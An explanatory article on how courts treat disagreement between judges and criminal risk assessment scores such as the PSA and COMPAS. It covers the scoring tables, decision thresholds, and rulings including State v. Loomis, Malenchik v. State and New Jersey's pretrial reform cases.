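# When a judge and an algorithmic risk score disagree: who prevails, and why no rule settles it

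## Risk scores, recommendations and three ways a judge can disagree

A criminal risk assessment tool uses statistics and recorded facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, to estimate the chance that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Courts consult these tools when they decide whether to jail a defendant before trial and when they pass sentence. Parole boards consult them before releasing a prisoner early. The tool advises but a person decides, so the two can conflict, as when the score points to release and the judge orders detention, or the reverse.

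Lawyers, economists and statisticians disagree about who should prevail when a judge and a risk score conflict, partly because "the judge overrode the score" can describe quite different events. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these tools, nearly all of it American, and provides a framework that helps to tell those events apart.

### From recorded facts to a score

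Most of these tools are simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that criminal justice agencies mainly use older statistical methods, and could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that many US courts use, is simple enough for a clerk to calculate by hand.

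The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, developed the PSA in 2013. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the national initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, prints the full points tables. The nine factors cover age at arrest, the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, past missed hearings and past sentences to incarceration. Each factor adds points towards one or more of three outcomes: missed court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event, and to have been rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring.

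In a hypothetical case, police have arrested a 21-year-old defendant for theft. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one hearing last year.

| Recorded fact | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
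| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| No other listed history | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No violence flag |

If the police had arrested him for a violent assault instead, two more points would have brought the violence total to 4 and triggered the flag. Both six-point scores would have stayed the same, because the seriousness of the current charge is not a factor in either.

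COMPAS, the other tool that dominates the debate, uses a wider range of facts. Its owner, the private company Equivant (formerly Northpointe), publishes little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that most defendants in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire at jail booking, and the software turned their answers into scores. The Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) lists criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency among the inputs to the general reoffending score. The violence score also uses problems with work and education.

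COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10. Northpointe (2012) let each buyer choose a comparison population, such as jail inmates or people under community supervision, and the score places a person within it. On the missed-court scale, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) counts 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 means the person ranks higher than most of the comparison group, but it does not by itself give the percentage chance that they will miss court. COMPAS scores also appear in reports prepared for sentencing, which is how COMPAS came before the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis* in 2016.

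### What the number means

A risk score gives the rate for a group. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research explains that the PSA's factors suggest how likely a person is to succeed on release, based on how other people with the same or similar factors behaved. *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, and the county's probation department, lists a success rate beside each score. A new-arrest score of 5 corresponds to a 55% chance of avoiding a new arrest, and a missed-court score of 4 to a 73% chance of appearing. About 45 of every 100 people who score like the young man in the example would therefore be arrested again, but the score cannot show whether he would be one of them.

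The rate also depends on the group and the place. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) plotted reoffending in Broward County against COMPAS scores and found that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (Policy Research Associates, 2025) checked the PSA against local results and found that the missed-court scale failed to separate people at higher risk from people at lower risk. The new-arrest scale did a fair job, and both scales predicted better for white people than for Native American people.

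Researchers usually report accuracy as the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guesswork gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The systematic reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite report AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and between 0.57 and 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. A typical tool therefore ranks such a pair correctly about two times out of three.

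That is real predictive power, but it leaves a judge plenty of room to think the score is wrong about a given person. The AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people, so a tool with a high AUC could still assign a 30% risk of reoffending to a group in which 15% reoffend. Very few validation studies report calibration, the match between stated and actual percentages. Nearly all the figures also come from people whom judges chose to release, which creates the problem of selective labels.

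Labels can mislead more than numbers do. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that the label "High Risk for Violence" is correct for only 8 to 17% of the people to whom current tools apply it. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "more likely than not" therefore greatly overestimates the risk.

### From the score to a recommendation

Local officials write a table, the decision framework, that turns scores (and often charges) into a recommendation, and the table varies from place to place. For the young man's scores of 4 and 5, the New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) recommends release with a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* gives him similar terms, with release under "intensive supervision" and two face-to-face meetings and two phone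 calls a month. The Calaveras table puts him on the middle of three release levels. New Jersey and New Orleans differ more in how they use the violence flag. In New Orleans the flag raises a defendant's risk level by one, while in New Jersey a flag together with a violent current charge leads to a recommendation against release.

Charges can override the score. In New Jersey, staff check the list of charges before they look at the grid. For murder or unlawful possession of a machine gun, the recommendation is "No Release Recommended" whatever the score. Certain other weapons charges move the recommendation up one level, which would add electronic monitoring or home detention in the young man's case. According to a New Jersey Judiciary directive (2022), a statute signed in June 2022 requires pretrial staff to recommend no release for specified firearm offences. The Arizona Judicial Branch's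 framework likewise assigns "maximum conditions" to defendants who have a violence flag or face a listed charge, such as robbery, before anyone consults the grid.

The PSA's backers now advise against much of this. Early users of the tool received a framework that combined scores with charges. In 2018 Arnold Ventures, which manages the foundation, replaced it with a "release conditions matrix", a grid that judges use only after deciding to release a defendant. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to drop recommendations of detention, arguing that only a hearing with full legal protections can justify jail. It also urges them to drop automatic increases for serious charges, which it says can undermine the research behind the tool. The group's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* avoids the word "recommendation" and calls the grid's levels "presumptive",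 meaning a starting point that the judge may depart from when other facts warrant it. New Jersey's November 2024 table still contains both detention recommendations and increases for charges.

An override is a decision by a judge that goes against the recommendation. A New Jersey judge who releases a man charged with a machine-gun offense overrides the recommendation but may still agree entirely with his risk score.

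### What the judge adds

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a compact notation for the rest of the process. Let Y be the event that everyone wants to predict, such as a rearrest. The tool works from recorded facts, X, and computes a prediction from them:

Ŷ_M = f(X)

The judge sees X as well, and also sees facts that no database holds, U. Their examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. The judge is open to noise too, written ε, which covers fatigue and cues such as a defendant's demeanour that tell little or nothing about what he will do. The human prediction is therefore

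Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε)

Here f and g stand for how the tool and the judge, respectively, turn information into a prediction. Their predictions could differ even when they have the same facts, because the tool applies one formula every time and judges often rely on rules of thumb.

The judge's decision, D, can depend on more than a forecast. A sentencing judge may also want to punish in proportion to the crime or to deter others. We therefore can't infer the judge's forecast, Ŷ_H, from D alone. A detention order looks the same whether the judge thought the defendant was dangerous or had another reason for it. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

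### Where to draw the line

Turning a prediction into a decision requires a threshold, the estimated risk above which a decision-maker detains. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the chance that the defendant will offend if released. Let C_D be the harm of detaining someone who would not have offended, and C_R the harm of releasing someone who would.

If the judge detains, the chance of a needless detention is 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_D. If the judge releases, the expected cost is p × C_R. Detention is the cheaper course when

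p × C_R > (1 − p) × C_D

and, with the terms in p gathered on one side, when

p > C_D / (C_D + C_R)

If a wrongful release and a needless detention are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 33% if a wrongful release is twice as bad, and rises to 75% if a needless detention is three times as bad. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) gives the same thresholds for these ratios.

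A framework implies such a ratio even if its drafters never wrote one down. New Jersey's grid recommends against release at a new-arrest score of 6 and, for most defendants, recommends monitored release at 5. In the Calaveras table, the rearrest rate is 53% for a score of 6 and 45% for a score of 5. If the same rates held in New Jersey, and ignoring missed court dates, the grid would start recommending against release at a rearrest risk somewhere between 45% and 53%. That threshold would treat a new arrest and a needless detention as about equally bad.

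The formula assumes that jailing someone who would have offended has no cost, an assumption that *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) states openly. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a more general rule that also assigns values to correct decisions. Their pretrial version, like *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), weighs the cost of detention against the crime it prevents. Every detention has a cost in this version, whether or not the detainee would have offended, so the threshold is the cost of a detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the threshold is 50%, compared with 33% under the simpler formula.

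The choice between the two is a value judgment. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, argue that American law bars pretrial punishment, so courts must count the harm of jail to the person detained in full, whether or not that person is guilty. They asked survey respondents to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime, and the median respondent rated a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault. By that measure, a month's detention makes sense only if the court can expect it to prevent at least as much harm as an aggravated assault causes. In one validation study, even the highest COMPAS risk group had only a 2.5% chance of a violent rearrest within a month, so a court would have to jail forty such people for a month to prevent one violent offence. A judge who rejects the survey method still faces the same problem, because constitutional doctrine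 requires courts to weigh safety against liberty without specifying how.

### One override, three meanings

Suppose a defendant's score corresponds to a 30% chance of a new offence. The local framework treats a wrongful release as 1.5 times as bad as a needless detention, so its threshold for detention is 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%. The defendant's 30% is below that, so the recommendation is release. Now suppose three judges hear this same case in separate courtrooms, and each orders detention.

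One of the judges has learned from a witness that the defendant threatened to come back and hurt her. No database holds the threat, so it belongs to U. This judge puts the risk at 55% and would have followed the recommendation without the new fact. She disagrees with the score about p, and the disagreement can be settled by evidence on whether he made the threat and whether people who make such threats offend at anything like that rate. The remedies are to give the defence a chance to answer the claim and perhaps to add a factor to the tool, if such threats turn up often and predict well. But a judge might reach 55% just as confidently because the defendant slouched and smirked, which is ε. One case will rarely show whether U or ε led to the estimate. That takes outcomes over many cases, and if the cause is ε, the remedy is to keep the judge closer to the score.

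In another courtroom the judge has no private information and accepts the 30%. He thinks a new crime is four times as bad as a needless detention, which puts his threshold at 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Neither a more accurate tool nor training in how to read it would change his mind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe such differences between strict and lenient judges as preferences for one type of error over another, which need not involve any failure of reasoning. They consider the choice of a threshold a normative matter that data cannot settle. These differences make a defendant's liberty depend on which judge hears his case. If that is a problem, the remedy is for a body with the authority, such as a legislature or an appeal court, to set the relative weight of the two errors for all judges.

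The third judge accepts both the 30% and the 40% but detains anyway, because the charge is grave and she thinks release would make light of it. Her decision serves an aim other than prediction. That would be unremarkable at sentencing, where retribution and deterrence are ordinary grounds. Before trial it is doubtful at best, because pretrial punishment is barred and some bail laws let judges consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Neither better information nor a different cost ratio would change her reasons. Her case needs a legal rule on whether gravity counts at this stage, and an appeal for the defendant if it does not. New Jersey instead writes its gravest charges into the framework, so a judge who detains on a murder charge agrees with the recommendation.

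Real cases are harder to classify than these, usually because of the seriousness of the charge. The Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research guide notes that a person with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence will score very low on the PSA. A judge who detains that person may believe the score gives too little weight to the charge as a sign of danger. She may think any new offence would be terrible, which raises C_R and lowers her threshold. Or she may feel that the accusation deserves jail. If she writes "seriousness of the offence" on the order, she could mean any of the three.

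## First position: the judge weighs the score freely

The supreme courts of Indiana, in 2010, and Wisconsin, in 2016, ruled that a sentencing judge may consider a risk score, and left it to the judge to decide how much weight to give it. On this view, a judge who disagrees with a score can give it little or no weight and doesn't have to explain that choice separately.

### Indiana: *Malenchik v. State*

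Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. Probation officers had assessed him with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a tool that covers factors including criminal history, work, family, companions, drugs and attitudes. He scored 41, which put him in the high-risk band. At sentencing, the judge mentioned the score twice, along with Malenchik's long record and his failures on probation. The judge sentenced him to six years, with two suspended and spent on probation. Malenchik appealed, arguing that the LSI-R was unreliable and discriminatory and that the judge should not have considered it.

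In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), all five justices of the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence and held that scores "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision. A score is not an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, meaning a fact that counts in its own right towards a longer or shorter sentence. One reason is that the LSI-R's developers state in their manual that they never designed it to help set a just penalty. Another is that the score depends partly on a probation officer's opinions, such as how much "room for improvement" a person shows in some part of life, and the judge who hears the evidence may form a different opinion.

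The justices did encourage judges to use scores when deciding how a person should serve a sentence, including which treatment programme to choose, what conditions of probation to set and whether to suspend all or part of the sentence. This last use makes the limit weaker than it looks, because a judge can rely on a low score to suspend a whole sentence and keep the person out of prison.

The justices left the weight of the score to "the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges". They also rejected the reasoning of *Rhodes v. State* (2008), in which Indiana's Court of Appeals had said that relying on a scoring model to determine a sentence was an abuse of discretion. Abuse of discretion is the deferential standard that appeal courts use to review choices the law leaves to the trial judge.

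### Wisconsin: *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him with five counts, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis said he drove the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but "read them in", which allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

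The Department of Corrections prepared a pre-sentence report that included a COMPAS assessment. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. In the report, the department warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether a person goes to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in sentencing. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as a high risk to the community. Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk tools. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

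Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the formula was secret, and that the score denied him an individualized sentence because it described a group. He also objected that the tool took his sex into account.

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices rejected all three claims:

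- **Secrecy.** Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed his answers, but he could check the 21 answers listed in his report, one of which recorded 12 earlier arrests. He could also argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.
- **Group data.** The justices accepted that a score would raise a due process problem if it determined the sentence. As one factor among several, they thought, it gave the judge fuller information about the individual.
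- **Sex.** Men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both. Loomis had also failed to show that the judge relied on his sex.

The justices upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS in future. A judge may not use a risk score to decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

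Every pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and give the judge five cautions:

- The developer treats the method as a trade secret and does not reveal how it weighs the factors.
- The scores come from group data, so they can pick out high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
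- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population. Its users must keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.
- The Department of Corrections was the intended user, for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole. Sentencing was not the purpose.

### What the limits leave open

These rules limit what a judge may do with a score alone, but they don't specify how much weight it may carry alongside other factors. The justices allowed judges to use COMPAS to help assess whether a person "can be supervised safely and effectively in the community", but not to determine whether that person goes to prison, which is nearly the same question when a judge is choosing between probation and prison.

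Suppose two judges each sentence a man, and the two men have the same record, the same offence and a COMPAS score of 9. One judge is undecided about probation and chooses prison because of the score. The other would have chosen prison without it. Both can name the offence and the record as factors that independently support the sentence, and an appeal court reading the two transcripts could not tell which man went to prison because of his score.

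Chief Justice Roggensack tried to draw the line more sharply in a separate opinion. She wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it for the sentence. Her distinction is hard to apply. There is little point in providing a score that never affects any sentence, but she did not say how large an effect turns consideration into reliance.

The justices could leave this unresolved because Judge Horne had said that he used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. He said this before the appeal, when he refused Loomis's request for a new sentencing hearing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". The case therefore settled that a judge may mention a score that doesn't affect the sentence, but left open how far a score may change one.

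### When the judge rejects the score

The judge and the score agreed that Loomis was high risk, so the case did not test a conflict either. The justices came closest to addressing one when they discussed the Department of Corrections, which expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool cannot detect. The justices wrote that staff should disregard scores that are inconsistent with other factors, and expected judges to use their discretion in the same way. They did not say how inconsistent a score must be to be disregarded.

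Two less famous cases did involve a conflict, and the judge's view prevailed in both. In *State v. Jordan John Samsa*, a Wisconsin Court of Appeals case, COMPAS had rated the defendant a low risk for both violent and nonviolent reoffending, but the sentencing judge treated him as a high risk. Samsa argued that the judge had wrongly relied on another part of the report, the scores for his treatment needs. According to extracts in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Sentencing court didn’t err in its interpretation or application of COMPAS report* (2014), the appeal judges took him to be arguing that a judge's discretion must yield to the tool, and called that "an untenable position". The justices in *Loomis* later quoted the appeal judges' view that a judge may accept some parts of a COMPAS report and reject others.

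The Indiana Supreme Court decided a similar conflict, *J.S. v. State* (2010), on the same day as *Malenchik*. A jury had convicted a man of two counts of child molesting. His LSI-R score was 13, in the low-risk band. The trial judge said that he would "discount" the score because someone had advised him that the tool was a poor measure in sexual abuse cases, and he imposed eight years in prison with no probation. The justices found no error. They explained that an appeal court can review a judge's reasons for a sentence, but not the relative weight he gave them. Even refusing to consider the score as a mitigating factor would have been lawful, because a score cannot serve as one. The result did not depend on whether the advice about sexual abuse cases was sound.

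In these courts, then, the judge prevails, however large the disagreement. In both cases, the judge was harsher than a low score suggested. A defendant would have no reason to challenge a judge who granted probation despite a high score.

### Later rulings in Iowa and Indiana

Iowa's Court of Appeals briefly took a stricter position. It found that a trial court had abused its discretion by considering risk tools at sentencing, because no statute or administrative rule specifically authorised their use (Iowa Judicial Branch, *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon*, 2018). In December 2018 the state's supreme court vacated that decision and a similar one in *State v. Guise* (Justia, *Iowa Supreme Court Decisions 2018*, 2018). It did not decide the constitutional issue, because it held that a defendant could not raise the due process argument for the first time on appeal (Iowa Supreme Court, 2018).

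Iowa's appeal judges have since treated risk information as a matter for the sentencing judge. Ryan Allen objected to an assessment that counted his unemployment before prison against him, although he now had a prison job. In March 2025 the Court of Appeals found that the judge had properly exercised discretion in considering it, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's (2025) summary. A month earlier, the same court had ordered a new sentencing for Sean Sheets (Iowa Judicial Branch, *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa*, 2025). Sheets had complained, among other things, that the trial judge failed to recognise that he had discretion to consider such information at all.

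The Indiana Court of Appeals still applied the rule from the two 2010 Indiana Supreme Court decisions when it decided *Morrell v. State* in 2019. None of these later rulings assigned a weight to a score or set out what a judge must do when he or she disagrees with one.

### The case for leaving the weight to the judge

Supporters of this position start from the principle that a sentence should fit the individual. The Indiana justices had earlier disapproved of any attempt to make a sentence "result from some algorithm" based on the number and type of crimes, and they repeated the point in *Malenchik*. Giving a risk score a fixed weight would have a somewhat similar effect, because it would shift the sentence of everyone with the same score in the same direction by the same amount, whatever else the judge knew about them.

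According to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence on COMPAS, even if he has never committed a violent offence. A judge who sees no violence in his file can discount the score. The judge may also have private information, such as that the offender has found a job. No rule written in advance could list all such facts, so someone has to be free to respond to them.

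A sentencing judge must also consider more than risk. The Wisconsin justices list deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation (keeping an offender away from the public) as the main purposes of a sentence, and note that predictions of future crime have no bearing on some of them. Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle how much risk should matter when a crime is serious but the offender is unlikely to repeat it. To fix the score's weight, a court would also have to fix how much risk matters relative to everything else the judge must consider.

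The last part of the argument is that the judge is responsible for the sentence. A named judge passes it in open court, must give reasons for it and can be reversed on appeal. Nobody at Northpointe is responsible in that way. If the score were binding, people the defendant never sees and cannot question would make part of the decision.

This is a strong case against letting a score dictate a sentence, but a weaker one for giving judges complete freedom. The argument about private information works only if judges respond mostly to facts that predict behaviour and not to noise such as a defendant's manner, and neither supreme court examined whether they do. The argument about responsibility assumes that other people can see how the judge used the score.

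### A factor with no stated weight

Critics attack that last assumption. *Loomis* required judges to read cautions about COMPAS, but a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, also titled *State v. Loomis*, objects that the cautions give judges little guidance on how much to discount a score. One caution mentions "questions" about minority offenders. Freeman (2016) recounts in *Algorithmic Injustice* that ProPublica found COMPAS had wrongly labelled 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge who reads only the caution learns neither the size of the reported gap nor the strength of the dispute, and so cannot tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7, as a 4 or as worthless. The Harvard comment adds that some judges may discount scores too much and overlook people who are low risk.

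If nobody knows how much weight the judge gave the score, the defendant cannot effectively contest that weight and an appeal court cannot check it. In Wisconsin, a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. Loomis could point to the sentencing transcript, where Judge Horne named the risk tools among his grounds for refusing probation, but the judge later said the tools had made no difference. That may well have been true, since Loomis had a long record and did not claim that the other factors were too weak to support his sentence. But because Judge Horne never stated a weight at sentencing, Loomis had no practical way to test what he said later. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

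The obvious reply is that no sentencing factor has a fixed weight. Indiana law lists eleven aggravating and eleven mitigating circumstances and lets judges consider others, without assigning a weight to any of them. Wisconsin judges must consider the gravity of the offence, the offender's character and the protection of the public, also without fixed weights. If an unstated weight were enough to disqualify a risk score, it would also disqualify most of what judges consider, and discretionary sentencing with it. The critics propose less than that. Freeman calls for a moratorium on COMPAS at sentencing, and the Harvard comment suggests excluding tools whose makers keep their methods secret. Neither asks for a fixed weight.

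The reply succeeds against the general form of the objection. But a risk score differs from remorse because it largely summarises facts the judge has already counted. According to Northpointe's own guide, COMPAS risk scores are based mainly on criminal history. Judge Horne cited Loomis's history on supervision and then the risk tools, which had drawn on answers about the same history. The Indiana justices considered this overlap in *Malenchik* and saw no problem, since evidence at sentencing often repeats itself. But although a judge knows when two witnesses are describing the same arrest, a judge who reads "high risk" beside a list of 12 arrests cannot see how much of the score comes from them, and may unknowingly count them twice.

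## Second position: the judge may depart from the score but must say why

In 2014, New Jersey's legislature told judges to consider a risk assessment before deciding whether to release a defendant. It left the decision with them but required them to explain any departure from the recommendation. On this view, the judge still prevails, but an appeal court can check the judge's reasons.

### What the New Jersey duty covers

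The Criminal Justice Reform Act, the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 31* (2014), replaced a system that depended on money bail. Courts must read it liberally, in favour of "primarily relying upon pretrial release by non-monetary means". The law presumes release for most charges. To overcome that presumption, a prosecutor must show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably ensure that the defendant comes to court, endangers nobody and does not obstruct the case. This standard falls between the ordinary civil one and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The law presumes detention only for murder and for crimes that can carry a life sentence.

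One sentence of section 23, *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2021), requires a judge whose order is "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" to explain it in the document that authorises release.

A judge must explain an order that departs from the recommendation, whatever the score. For the young man charged with theft, scores of 4 and 5 led to a recommendation of release with a phone call and a meeting every other week. A New Jersey judge who dropped the meetings or added electronic monitoring would have to explain why. A judge who ordered exactly the recommended terms would not have to explain anything, even if the judge thought the scores were badly wrong.

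Read literally, the sentence does not cover a judge who detains someone against a recommendation of release, because that judge signs no release document. New Jersey's Chief Justice, Rabner (2018), described a broader duty in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes*, one that applies whenever a court does not follow a recommendation. Neither version specifies how good the explanation must be.

### *State v. C.W.*: a judge who agreed with the score

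The law took effect on January 1, 2017, and within weeks an appeal court had a case in which a judge had departed from the recommendation without explaining why. C.W. was 20. Prosecutors in Ocean County had charged him with attempting to sexually assault a child under 13 and with endangering her welfare, and they asked the judge to detain him. His PSA scores were 1 out of 6 for the risk of missing court and 2 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and he had no violence flag. The recommendation was nonetheless "Release Not Recommended", followed by the terms that should apply if the judge released him anyway. The judge released him to home detention with electronic monitoring, citing his low scores, his ties to the area and his job prospects.

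The score and the recommendation conflicted because they rested on different facts. Judge Sabatino (2017), in *State of New Jersey v. C.W.*, cites training slides from the tool's developers, which list charges, including sexual assault, that should usually lead to a recommendation of detention "regardless of the risk assessment results". Neither the county prosecutor nor the state's lawyer could tell the appeal judges whether the recommendation was automatic for such charges, but Rabner confirmed a year later that it was.

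The score was also incomplete, since the PSA ignores juvenile records. In 2010 a family court had found that C.W. committed acts amounting to attempted sexual assault. He violated probation twice, and in 2013 the court ordered three years in a juvenile facility. An evaluation for the state's sex offender register later put him in the highest of three risk tiers, although he had appealed and part of that classification was under reconsideration. He had no missed hearings on his record partly because he had been in custody for several of the relevant years.

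C.W.'s juvenile record, which arguably mattered most to his risk, affected neither the score nor the recommendation. If the charge alone produced the recommendation, a man with the same charge and no juvenile record would have received the same one. Only the judge could weigh the record, and the judge mentioned it briefly without explaining why it made no difference.

The release order gave no reasons beyond a reference to the oral ruling. On January 31 the appeal judges directed the trial judge to supply the written explanation that the law requires. The judge's statement two days later cited the low scores again and did not mention the recommendation. On March 21 the appeal judges sent the case back, partly for that reason. They also wanted details of the probation violations and the risk tier, and they doubted that the judge had properly considered public safety or the fact that the child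 lived about 100 feet from C.W.'s home.

The appeal judges suspected that confusing wording had caused the judge to omit an explanation. The form said "Release Not Recommended" but then listed conditions of release, so a judge could think detention and strict release were equally good choices. The court administration had dropped that format on March 2. But the appeal judges held that a judge must explain a departure from the recommendation, even if a computer issues the same one for everyone facing a given charge.

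Sabatino also explains how an appeal court treats an unexplained departure. The court normally asks only whether a detention ruling was an abuse of discretion, but it treats inadequate reasons as a legal error, which it reviews afresh. A judge who says too little therefore loses the deference the court would otherwise give. Even so, the appeal judges did not substitute their own decision in this case. They declined the prosecutors' request to order detention, and C.W. stayed on release, under strict conditions, while the trial judge reconsidered.

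### How much a "no release" recommendation weighs

Requiring judges to explain a departure does not settle how strong the recommendation is as evidence, and New Jersey has changed its position on this twice.

In 2016 a committee advising New Jersey's supreme court wanted the legislature to presume detention for more crimes. In its report, the committee named several, including robbery, carjacking, sexual assault and manslaughter, and noted that the decision framework would generally advise against release on these charges. The legislature did not extend the presumption. A majority of the committee proposed a weaker measure, a court rule, over the objections of the Public Defender and the American Civil Liberties Union.

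That rule, Rule 3:4A(b)(5), allowed a judge to treat a recommendation against release as prima facie evidence, enough to overcome the presumption of release if the defence did not rebut it. In *C.W.* the prosecutor first argued that such a recommendation created a presumption of detention, which the defendant would have to rebut. He withdrew the argument at the hearing, but the appeal judges rejected it anyway to guide other courts. Because the rule said that a judge "may" rely on the recommendation, a judge could find it insufficient even if the defence presented nothing.

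Hassan Travis's case exposed a deeper problem with the rule. Police charged him with first-degree robbery, assault and weapons offences after a shooting in Newark. He had no convictions or missed hearings and scored 1 on both PSA scales. The robbery charge alone led to a recommendation against release, and the judge detained him, citing the recommendation among several grounds. Travis argued that the rule allowed detention based on a charge for which the legislature presumes release.

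On May 1, 2018, Rabner, writing for a unanimous supreme court, agreed that the rule could work that way. He held that a recommendation based only on the charge cannot by itself justify detention unless the charge is murder or carries a possible life sentence. The justices removed the prima facie language from the rule. They did not decide whether the judge should have detained Travis, who had since pleaded guilty and was no longer in custody.

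Prosecutors had asked the justices to keep prima facie weight for recommendations based on high scores. This was the only proposal that would have attached a legal consequence to the prediction. The justices turned it down without ruling on its merits, because they thought a rule that applied to only some recommendations would cause mistakes. Judges must still consider every recommendation and may "rely heavily" on it, but each judge decides how heavily.

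The 2022 statute that makes pretrial staff recommend no release for specified firearm offences (L. 2022, c. 43, in force from June 30) also restored part of what the justices had removed. The statute covers gun crimes that carry a mandatory prison term under the Graves Act, with listed exceptions. If the judge finds probable cause that the defendant committed one of them, section 19(g) allows the recommendation to serve as prima facie evidence against release. The clause appears in the New Jersey Revised Statutes under *Pretrial detention for certain eligible defendants requested by prosecutor* (2023), and the supreme court amended its rule to match on August 1, 2022.

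In *Criminal Justice Reform*, a directive to the state's courts, Grant (2022) stresses the limits of the change. The presumption of release still applies to these defendants, and the prosecutor must still prove the need for detention by clear and convincing evidence. The law covers machine guns, assault firearms and sawed-off shotguns, and crimes such as burglary and first-degree robbery when the defendant also faces a firearms charge. It excludes some offences that sound common, including possession of a handgun without a permit. Courts may not treat any other recommendation against release as prima facie evidence.

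The result is odd if the recommendation is seen as a forecast. One defendant could have a new-arrest score of 6 and face a charge of burglary without a weapon, while another has scores of 1 and is charged with possessing a sawed-off shotgun. The framework recommends against release for both. The tool rates only the first defendant as high risk, yet only the second recommendation can serve as prima facie evidence, because New Jersey law gives the extra weight to the charge.

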